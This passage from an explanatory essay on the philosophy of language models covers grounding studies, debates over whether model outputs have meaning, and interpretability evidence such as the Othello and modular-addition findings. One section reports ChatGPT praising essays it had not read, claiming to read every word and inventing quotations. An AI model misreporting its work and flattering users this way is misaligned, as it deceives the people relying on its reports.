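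Xu and colleagues tried to measure what a learner can get from language and what it misses. They used ratings that thousands of people had given to about 4,400 English words. Some ratings were for general features, such as how pleasant or concrete the thing is, and others were for how much people experience it through each of six senses or through actions with each of five parts of the body. They gave four models almost the same instructions as the people had received, ran each model four times and compared its ratings with those of individual people. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

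| Model | Learned from | General features | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Agreement was strongest for general features, weaker for the senses and weakest for actions, as you would expect if people seldom describe how they move. GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people connect with sight. But the two models differ in other ways, and the companies have not published the details of their training. Gemini also learned from images, and it did no better than the text-only models on the senses.

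These models are now several generations old, and later work suggests that some of the gap is easy to close. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on people's ratings of how strongly they associate words with senses and actions. On English test words, the correlation between the model's pattern of ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 on the same English words, while training on questions and answers helped much less. A model can therefore learn to predict how strongly people associate a rose with smell without having smelled one, so a high score on such a test is not evidence of experience.

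A rating question also names the feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They then sorted the answers into kinds, as psychologists had done with people's answers. No model's pattern correlated with the human one above 0.37, whereas they estimated that two groups of people would reach 0.97. The models offered more verbal associations than people did and fewer feelings and inner states, and larger models were no closer to people. But when the researchers asked how strongly each of 751 nouns related to features such as emotion, touch and morality, the best model's correlation with people was 0.76, against about 0.89 between people. The models' ratings mostly reflect the connections people make between abstract words and feelings,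 but their lists include those connections less often. A dictionary writer might answer in the same way, so the gap is better evidence of how models use words than of whether they understand them.

### When the octopus gets a camera

Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict strings of text. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning if its training data also included photographs, or records of whether a conversation had succeeded. Developers have since added both, training models on captioned pictures and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Such a model can pick out the coconut in a photograph, which is the test that O was bound to fail. As it stands, the argument does not apply to most of the models that people use today.

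Tools change the situation further because they let a model take actions and see the results. Such a model, called an agent, can write a program, run it and read the error message. If it deletes a file, it can no longer open that file. Bender and Koller say that people's intents can be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems. O knew the islands only through what A and B wrote about them, but an agent that deletes files acts on the files themselves. Its use of the word "file" can fail in the same way as ours, and it can notice the failure and try again.

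*Agentic Large Language Models* gives reasons for caution. The feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and it changes the model permanently only if the developers use it in further training. The agent can't hurt itself by making a mistake. The book reports no known test of whether acting this way changes how a model represents the meanings of words. Searle would add, as he did about the robot, that a camera only supplies more symbols.

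The octopus argument still supports a more modest claim about such models. A model that has only descriptions to go on will miss whatever people don't put into words, such as how heavy a coconut is or how a rope feels just before it slips. It may also miss what a speaker wants when the words don't make this clear and the model can't see what she sees. More text will help only if somebody has written these things down, and cameras will help only with what is visible, which leaves out much of what people learn about ropes by handling them.

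The octopus knows a lot about which messages follow which, and may have picked up some facts about the islands from them. A takes the octopus's words in their ordinary English sense. The octopus can answer new small talk, but not a request that depends on things nobody has described to it. It might understand "prime number" fully and "justice" in part, but its grasp of "coconut" would be thin at best, because it wouldn't recognize one.

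## Do a language model's sentences mean anything?

The islander who reads the octopus's messages takes its words in their ordinary English sense. She could be right to do so even if the octopus understands nothing, because a page in a book means something without understanding anything. Suppose a father has a list saying that his daughter's cricket pads are in the car, her ball is in the hall cupboard and her bat is in the garage. He pastes the list into a language model and asks where the bat is. It replies, "The bat is in the garage", and he finds it there. Did the sentence mean that the bat was in the garage, or did he only take it that way?

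The model produces its reply piece by piece. A program first cuts the father's text into tokens, which are common strings of characters and not always words. OpenAI's program for GPT-4 cuts "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", as Baggio and Murphy note in *On the referential capacity of language models*. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The", "bat" might get 90 per cent and "cricket" 5 per cent. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely token. The probabilities depend on parameters adjusted in training, so nobody wrote the reply the father received or decided which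 kind of bat it was about.

### From a photocopier to a language model

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and the printing press, because they pass on what people have already written. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and classes them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. It argues that seeing them primarily as intelligent agents is a mistake. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) repeats the argument and calls it a category error to think of models as self-motivated agents in the making.

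This claim is about what kind of thing a model is and how to study its effects. It leaves open what "The bat is in the garage" means when a model produces it. A library contains only sentences that somebody wrote, but models constantly produce new ones, so anyone who compares the two has to explain where the new sentences get their meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning their output has must be derivative, coming from words that people wrote and meant. Lederman and Mahowald develop the idea by considering a series of machines.

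Suppose the wind blows a neighbour's note, "The bat is in the garage", into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The copy means what the note meant, so if the neighbour was writing about an animal, the copy is about an animal too. It doesn't matter that nobody intended to make the copy, because its marks come from the neighbour's in the right way.

An n-gram model draws each word from the words that followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. If n is 1,000, the previous 999 words will almost always have occurred together only once, so there is only one word to draw. The model therefore reproduces its training text word for word, and its output has meaning for the same reason the photocopy does.

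At the other extreme, n is 1, and the model draws every word at random from all the words in its training text, as if it were picking a printed word and copying it. Each copied word keeps its meaning, so "bat" from a book about caves still refers to the animal. But if the model drew "The bat is in the garage", Lederman and Mahowald would say that the sentence as a whole meant nothing, because the words came together by accident, like the poem that the waves left on the beach.

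A two-word model does little better. It draws "garage" based only on "the", so "bat" has no influence on how the sentence ends.

A program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name drawn at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody had ever written this, and it is false, but Lederman and Mahowald think it has a meaning. The names come from people who used them to refer, and the program reliably keeps the structure of a sentence that somebody wrote. New text can therefore inherit the meanings of its words from earlier uses and the "glue" between them from the structure of earlier sentences.

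Grammar alone cannot be the glue, because some grammatical strings are nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose a property they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. The poem on the beach is intelligible too, so intelligibility is not the same as meaning. What matters is whether the text is intelligible because the training text was. They suggest a rough test:

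1. If the training text is intelligible, does the model reliably produce intelligible text?
2. If the training text is gibberish, does the model produce gibberish?

Language models pass both parts. It doesn't matter that they work on fragments of words, because a photocopier works on patches of light and dark and its copies still have meaning. It also doesn't matter that some of their output is false, since "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false but intelligible.

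On this account, the model's reply to the father means that the bat is in the garage. Its words come from countless human uses of "bat" and "garage", and the model combined them in a way that depends on how people combine words intelligibly. The father's list also influenced every step. The account is most convincing for the copying machines, where each word has one original. The model's "bat" has no single original, because its parameters were shaped by uses of the word for both animals and sports equipment, so something else has to settle which kind of bat the sentence is about.

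### A name for something new

Lederman and Mahowald then raise an objection to the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure and describe them under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that followed the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had ever called him that, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text.

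In a second example, a model draws a picture with typed characters and names and describes its parts. Suppose the father's daughter asks for a picture of a house, and the model adds a small winged shape and the caption "Norbert is in the garage". Norbert did not exist until the model drew him, so nobody can have referred to him before.

If the names refer, the library view has to find the human intentions that make them do so. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look, besides the training text:

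- **Training on people's preferences.** People rate a model's replies, and their aims might give its words their reference. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without this training could also introduce new names.
- **The makers.** The maker of a very precise thermometer intends each reading to stand for a temperature, even one that nobody has ever thought about. The makers of a model might have a similar general intention about its words. But suppose one team built a model only to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built the same model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that only the chatbot's words would mean anything.
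- **The user.** The daughter may intend "Norbert" to name whatever the caption describes. But a machine that sent random prompts might happen to send hers, and they think that the name would still refer.
- **The reader.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that we should interpret such text in the way that gives its reader the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but too generous. Suppose frogs evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frogs would not be using an English word.

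The objection about the makers seems weaker than the others. Anyone who accepts that Dennett's drinks machine detected a different coin in Panama should not find it strange that the same program produces meaningful names for one owner and mere measurements for another. Storms also get their names from lists that people drew up before anyone could have had a particular storm in mind.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that models have intentions. They find support in interpretationism, their name for a view of belief held by Dennett and Donald Davidson, on which a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, apply in many circumstances and be easy to use. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably add that Lu teaches students and reads French.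 We could in principle predict this from the model's billions of parameters, but it is far easier to predict it by supposing that the model believes what we told it. If the model then kept contradicting itself about Lu, the hypothesis would stop being useful.

Lederman and Mahowald claim only that new names are some evidence that models have attitudes in the interpretationist sense. Interpretationism allows spiders and fish to have beliefs, so they do not conclude that models are conscious or intelligent. Someone who rejects interpretationism can keep the library view and say that "Norbert" refers to nothing until the daughter starts using it. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this answer, although it implies that a caption which seems meaningful is not.

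### "A bat is stuck in the window"

If models have no intentions, some philosophers think that the trouble extends far beyond new names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
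3. So their output has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. A woman called Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said was false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it otherwise.

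Many other expressions can be taken in more than one way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses, and the glasses may belong to either. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds but false if she is comparing him with adults. Even unambiguous words have their meanings only by convention, so what they mean depends on which conventions the speaker follows. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto and may be about a car in London.

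Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think speakers have to reflect on any of this. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts of the two kinds of bat and that a thought containing one of them leads her to speak.

To support the second premise, they describe how a model works. It receives tokens as numbers, and the same kind of model could process protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in the input shows that the numbers stand for words. It is trained only to predict tokens. The string "bat" always has the same vector, whichever kind of bat the writer meant. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers the subway line and then finds the words. They argue that a model has no memories of the places and only calculates which token is likely to come next.

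On their view, there is no fact about whether the father's reply concerns a cricket bat or an animal. He assumes it concerns a cricket bat because he asked about one.

The remark about vectors is true only of the first step, because in later layers the vector for "bat" changes with the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, cite research by Andy Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate groups for its different senses. When the father's list mentions pads and a ball, the model's internal state for "bat" will very probably be in the sports group, and this state affects which words follow. That comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita, whose words come from one of two concepts. They can reply that a vector, unlike a concept, has infinitely many possible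 interpretations, but so does a pattern of nerve firings, and they do not conclude from this that Sita means nothing.

### Replies to the argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss three ways to resist their conclusion. One is the externalism of Putnam and Burge, which holds that Putnam's "elm" refers to elms because of how other people use the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that a speaker borrows a word's reference only if she intends to. This is why someone who calls her dog "Elm" is not talking about trees when she uses its name. They think a model cannot have the intention that borrowing requires.

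Others appeal to conceptual role, as Piantadosi and Hill did for the octopus. This works best for words like "and", whose meaning may lie in rules of inference, such as inferring "A" from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when two switches are on can have the same structure, but it doesn't mean "and". The rules define the word only if A and B stand for sentences that already mean something.

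They also reject the comparison of a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning because the machine preserved what Carson wrote. A very careless handwritten copy might not preserve it. To show that models don't preserve meaning, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had all the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and give the same replies. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility.

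This last argument proves less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye need. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page in either language, and each copy would mean what its original meant. They accept this about photocopies. Defenders of the library view can therefore say that the model's "bat" means one thing if English speakers wrote its training text and another if the imagined people did. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth likewise meant different things by "water", although everything in their heads was alike.

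If the output is meaningless, it is puzzling that we learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent English speaker produced it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She takes "bat" to mean the animal because the reply is relevant only on that reading, and because that reading is more likely to teach her something. The father also pretends that a competent speaker produced the words he reads, which is how he gets to the garage.

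This explains why the output is useful, but it works only because the output fits the interpretation so well. Someone who pretended that cracks in a wall were English sentences would learn very little, however charitably she read them. A model's replies are informative when read as English because they come from a vast amount of English text. Defenders of the library view would say that this connection gives the replies their meaning.

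### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen rely on the same connection, but they ask only whether a model's words refer. In their version of Putnam's ant example, ants leave a trail that resembles the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, texts the same sentence. Unlike the ants, Luke has said something, and it is false of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke may know nothing else about Peano and have read the name only once, in an article with the same mistake. The name he uses still refers to Peano because its history leads back to Peano.

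Like the octopus, a model trained only on text receives only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have histories too, because the people who wrote them were using them to refer to things. Luke's case shows that a word's history can count even if the reader doesn't know it. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate only through text on a screen. They think most people would accept that he can refer to Peano.

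The comparison is not quite fair, because Izzy has a human mind, and few people doubt that he can intend something. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need a lightweight intention to use words as their community does. They leave open whether models can have this intention, but warn against demanding more of models than of children. They do not think a speaker needs a further intention to settle what an ambiguous word means. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the surrounding words and the model's internal state may show whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird.

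In the father's sentence, this gives a plausible account of "bat" and "garage" as kinds of thing, but not yet of which garage he means. Baggio and Murphy, replying to Mandelkern and Linzen, argue that such histories explain only a narrow range of words, chiefly names and words for natural kinds such as "water". It is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" or "love" would start from. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when the speaker is, and a model is not in any relevant place. "Us" depends on whom the speaker has in mind.

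Baggio and Murphy also doubt that a model belongs to a speech community. They compare it with Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* video games whose voice comes from recordings of a dead man. In their view, words do not refer to anything; only people do, using words and their ideas of the world. They agree that it matters whether we can call a model's output false. If "Peano taught in Bologna" means nothing when a model writes it, we can criticise only our own interpretations. They propose that the output can be about Peano or electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to anything.

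This may be enough for a biography or a summary of a physics paper, but the father needs to know which garage to look in. The conversation can settle this, since his list mentions one garage. Similarly, "You are here" on a map at the start of a mountain path identifies a place, although the map is not a speaker. But somebody put the map there for that purpose, while only the father's question ties the model's sentence to his house.

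### Can a sentence mean something nobody intended?

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that most of these writers accept too much of the traditional theory. They set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots' output is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if whoever produces it has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

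Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and interpretationists can reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing that it is false even of people. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, and so say "bat" without intending to. If a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead, her answer is false, not meaningless, and she loses the point.

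On their account, a sound or mark is a particular word because of the process that selected it. A speaker has a mental store of words, each with a history that goes back to the people who coined it. "Racket" for a noise and "racket" for tennis are two words with separate histories. They think a model also acquires separate items for the two words. At first, its vectors for all uses of "racket" are much alike, but training pushes some towards "serve" and "tennis" and others towards "din" and "banging". Once the model has selected a word, the word has its conventional meaning, just as a chess program's moves are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

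This theory agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about Sita. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. Selection explains her case as well as intention does, so the case doesn't show that intention matters. But slips of the tongue do not fully support Stone and Stojnić either. The quiz contestant still intended to speak English and to answer a question, so her slip doesn't show that words would keep their meaning if nobody intended anything at all.

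Stone and Stojnić also deny that speakers' intentions settle what pronouns and similar words refer to. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". According to the linguist Andrew Kehler, people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make more sense. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of grammar fix what a pronoun refers to. Similar rules would make "the garage" in the father's reply refer to the one on his list, because it is the most prominent garage in the conversation. Not everyone will hear the Thatcher sentence this way, and a rule that holds for some pronouns may not hold for every phrase that depends on context.

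They treat "Marion Starlight" in the same way. Suppose a friend playing the renaming game wants to describe the politician Paul Barras but misremembers the facts and describes Robespierre instead. On their view, the text is about Robespierre. This is doubtful, because a description does not always determine whom a name refers to. Luke's sentence was about Peano although it described what Gödel did. It might be more natural to say the friend gave Barras a new name and then told falsehoods about him.

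The best argument from those who call a language model's output meaningful is that critics have to treat it as meaningful to call it false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It lavishly praised an essay that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was actually reading her work, it replied that it was reading every word, and included quotations that she had never written. To say that these replies were false, we have to take them in their ordinary English sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say instead that the replies would be false if an English speaker had written them. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, and worry that they would make all meaning, including that of human speech, depend on how readers see it.

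### Meaning and the reader

Some philosophers accept that meaning depends on readers without concluding that it is an illusion. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that communication is complete only when the recipient understands an utterance. A model can take part in communication because its output is neither random nor entirely predictable, and people can interpret it and respond. But the exchange is one-sided, because people decide whether a reply is correct, they alone are responsible for the consequences, and the reply has no authority until someone accepts it. Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would not change this, because the asymmetry depends on the model's position among people rather than its abilities.

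On this view, the reply the father receives acquires its meaning when he reads it and treats it as an answer. If the bat isn't in the garage, he is the one who counts the reply as a mistake. But Popper's unread tables of logarithms raise a difficulty, because a reply that nobody opens seems to have the same meaning as one that somebody reads. A reader can also misread a reply. It would be better to say that a reply means what a competent reader could take it to mean. This requires a standard that does not depend on the particular reader, which Fenoglio finds in shared human practices.

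Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, also looks for meaning in shared practice, but gives models a larger part in it. The father can infer from "The bat is in the garage" that it is not in the car. If he writes that he has since moved it to the hall, the model's next reply will probably take this into account. Leighton distinguishes this responsiveness to norms from ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments that others can hold one to. Models have only the responsiveness, but Leighton thinks that is enough to make their sentences meaningful contributions. He argues that Grice's conditions suit careful human assertion but should not be required of all language, since a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit is already using language.

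Leighton's example of the child is weaker than it looks, because she does want the biscuit. His examples of maps and scientific models are better, because they have content that we can check but no desires. They are more like the schoolbook than like a speaker, so his argument is better support for the claim that a language model's sentences mean something than for the claim that the model speaks.

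### Asserting, lying and testifying

Stone and Stojnić argue that a model's sentences could be meaningful even if the model is not telling us anything. The refrigerator's screen displays a meaningful sentence, but the refrigerator does not ask anyone to close the door. These writers disagree about what else assertion requires. If asserting something requires an intention to make somebody believe it, interpretationists may allow that models can make assertions, but defenders of the library view cannot. If it requires taking responsibility for what one has said, Fenoglio's argument counts against models asserting anything, whatever their intentions. He leaves open whether future institutions could put artificial systems in a position to take such responsibility.

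On the usual account, to lie is to assert what you believe to be false in order to deceive. The claim that ChatGPT was reading every word of Guinzburg's essays was false, and she had reason to be angry. But it was a lie only if the system believed the claim was false and aimed to deceive her, which depends on the system and not on what the English words mean. The company that offers the product can be at fault either way, because it can foresee how customers will understand the words. This is true even on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, since a meaningless string that readers will predictably take as an assurance can do the same harm as a false assurance.

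Whether a model's output has meaning also affects how we learn from it. When a friend tells us that bats are mammals, we rely partly on her honesty and her willingness to stand by what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if a model's output is meaningless, it isn't testimony, and we need another account of how we gain knowledge from it. On the library view, we would be relying on the people who wrote the training text, but usually we can't find out who they were, and none of them vouched for the new sentence. The tables of logarithms are a better comparison, because their reader depends on a reliable calculation and not on anyone's word. The father would then have to ask how often replies like this one are right, which he can't judge from a confident tone.

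A language model's sentences have their ordinary English meaning, at least in a derived sense, though it is less certain what a newly invented name refers to. The sentences can pass on knowledge if the process that produces them is reliable. The model can answer questions that nobody prepared for, but the meaning of its answers does not show whether it understands them.

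## Evidence for and against understanding in language models

The father found the bat because the model's sentence was true, and a note from his daughter would have helped him just as much. Whether the model understood his question is a separate matter, and people who disagree about it often disagree about what would count as evidence. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a review from 2026, show this with two imaginary programs that predict how far a dropped object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for certain times, such as one second and two seconds. EQUATION calculates the distance d from the time t:

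d = ½gt²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects real measurements, so EQUATION gets only 76 per cent of the answers right on one test, while LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent. A Dr Benchmark might conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. A Dr Decode might prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between distance and time.

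Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree about the scores, but Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists at least partly in getting good scores, whereas Dr Decode thinks the scores are only evidence of something inside the program. Testing the programs on a new question may bring their views closer. If someone asks about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry. So even someone who cares only about what a program can do has a reason to prefer EQUATION, if new questions count.

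Chen and colleagues also imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal states that correspond to the main features of anxiety, and another has excellent test results. A third points to how training connected the system with anxiety, and a fourth asks whether it experiences anything. They could accept one another's findings and still disagree. If understanding requires consciousness, as Searle thought, test results and internal states cannot settle the question, but they count for much more if it requires only the right abilities.

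Claims about understanding are also clearer when they specify the system and the subject. A model may fail at a logic puzzle on its own but solve it when a person prompts it to work step by step, so perhaps the person and the model together understand the puzzle. And a model could understand a board game without understanding anxiety.

### Why good answers are not enough

GPT-4 can score in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Such a score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people seldom get it without having studied a lot of law, but a model may get it some other way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish a system's performance on a task from its competence, the underlying ability the task is meant to measure. A model may score well without that ability because its training text included the exam questions or similar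 ones, or because it picked up on features that merely happen to go with correct answers. It may also have the ability and score badly because something unrelated interferes. A model cannot store a reply to every possible conversation, because there are too many, but it could still rely on a large stock of crude rules.

Knowing how a model was trained also doesn't settle whether it understands. Millière and Buckner describe the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because developers train a model to predict text, predicting text is all it does. By analogy, natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but a bird that finds its way across an ocean is still navigating. Researchers have to examine a model to find out what it learned in order to predict text.

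### Concepts and facts inside a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do by reading and changing its internal states. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings from this field to argue that models can have three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding means representing facts about how things are connected and keeping track when those facts change. Principled understanding means grasping a rule that links many facts.

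The researchers' main example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. We can picture a token's vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a direction in this space, which they call a "feature", along which the vectors moved when the text was about the bridge. The feature was also active for "the colored bridge in SF", for descriptions in other languages and for pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model what its physical form was, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

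That last step matters because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner hold that an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing". Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal state whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the state carries that information. Erasing the information makes the model worse at matching verbs to subjects, so the model was using it. Suppose the model instead writes "is", and the probe shows that the state for "keys" registered as singular. If correcting the state also corrects the verb, it is reasonable to say that the model misrepresented the subject as singular.

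The best-known evidence that a model can track a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on which square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that they had trained a small language model on such lists alone, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to continue games with legal moves, even when the games began with an opening they had excluded from its training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

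Li compared the model to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their moves in a board game. One day the crow begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The researchers' probes could read the contents of the squares from the model's internal states, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simpler probes also worked if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". When the researchers changed a disc in the internal state, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found very similar internal boards in larger and newer models.

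Later work found that the model does track the board, but it seems to do so by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by a single consistent method. Near the end of a game, it apparently relies less on its representation of the board and more on shortcuts.

### How a network learned to add

Nanda's group also examined how a network goes from memorising sums to calculating them, which is the clearest case of what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding. The sums wrapped around like hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, but they did so at 113 instead of 12. So 55 + 71 came to 13 instead of 126. The researchers trained a very small model on some of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and kept others back to test it.

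The model soon got all its training sums right and did badly on the others, as a pupil would who had learned a list. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it suddenly got nearly all the new ones right as well. This happened only if training also penalised large parameters, which favours simple solutions over long lists. The researchers then examined the network and found that it was doing something like this:

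1. It turns each number into an angle. One step on the clock is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees.
2. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
3. It combines the coordinates to get those of the two angles together, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is the point at 401.4 degrees. That is the same point as 41.4 degrees, so the circle takes care of subtracting 113.
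4. It gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between this point and the answer's own point. The answer 13 lies at 41.4 degrees and gets the highest possible score, 1.

But 14 is only one step away and scores 0.998. The network solves this problem by doing the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. We can see why this works with two circles, one turning twenty times as fast as the other.

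| Answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 14 but puts 13 close to 30, so the slow circle is needed to tell those two apart. The real network used five circles.

To see how the method developed, the researchers tested the network at various points in training, first with the method disabled and then with everything else disabled. The network first memorised the sums, then built the method while it still had its memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. The sudden improvement came in this last stage, although the method had been forming for some time.

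### From inner structure to understanding

The network adds by a general method, but so does a pocket calculator. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that an engineer put the method into the calculator, whereas the network learned its own. This difference is interesting, but it isn't enough to show understanding. A cuckoo chick has an excellent method that evolved by natural selection, yet it has no idea why it pushes out the other eggs. The network can also use its method only to answer sums in one format. It could not work out what a 113-hour clock will show after a long sleep, just as the man with Levesque's pamphlet could not count his eggs.

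Representing something is not enough for understanding either. McCarthy's thermostat has a state that carries information about the temperature and controls the heating, and a candle can make that state wrong. The thermostat meets the conditions that Millière and Buckner describe about as well as the network with the wrong verb does. A language model has millions of features and combines them in ways that no thermostat can. On Dennett's view, this difference of degree is what matters. If so, the case for understanding depends on how the features work together across many tasks, and finding a single feature, however striking, is little evidence of how they do.

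Researchers have so far found a mixture of mechanisms in language models. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the total at about 92 and others to work out the last digit, which together give 95. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it uses one path that favours sports in general and another that leads from Jordan to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. Some mechanisms apply general principles and others reproduce memorized material. We usually can't tell from an answer which kind produced it.

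They still think it is justified to say that a model understands when it uses the better mechanisms, which seems fair if understanding doesn't require consciousness. The findings refute the claim that models only count which words follow which, but they don't show that a model used a principle on any particular occasion. Correct answers alone can't show that either.

### Orbits without gravity

Astronomy provides an unusually direct test of whether a model that learns to predict also learns the underlying principles. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many things other than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts like Kepler would also arrive at Newton's law.

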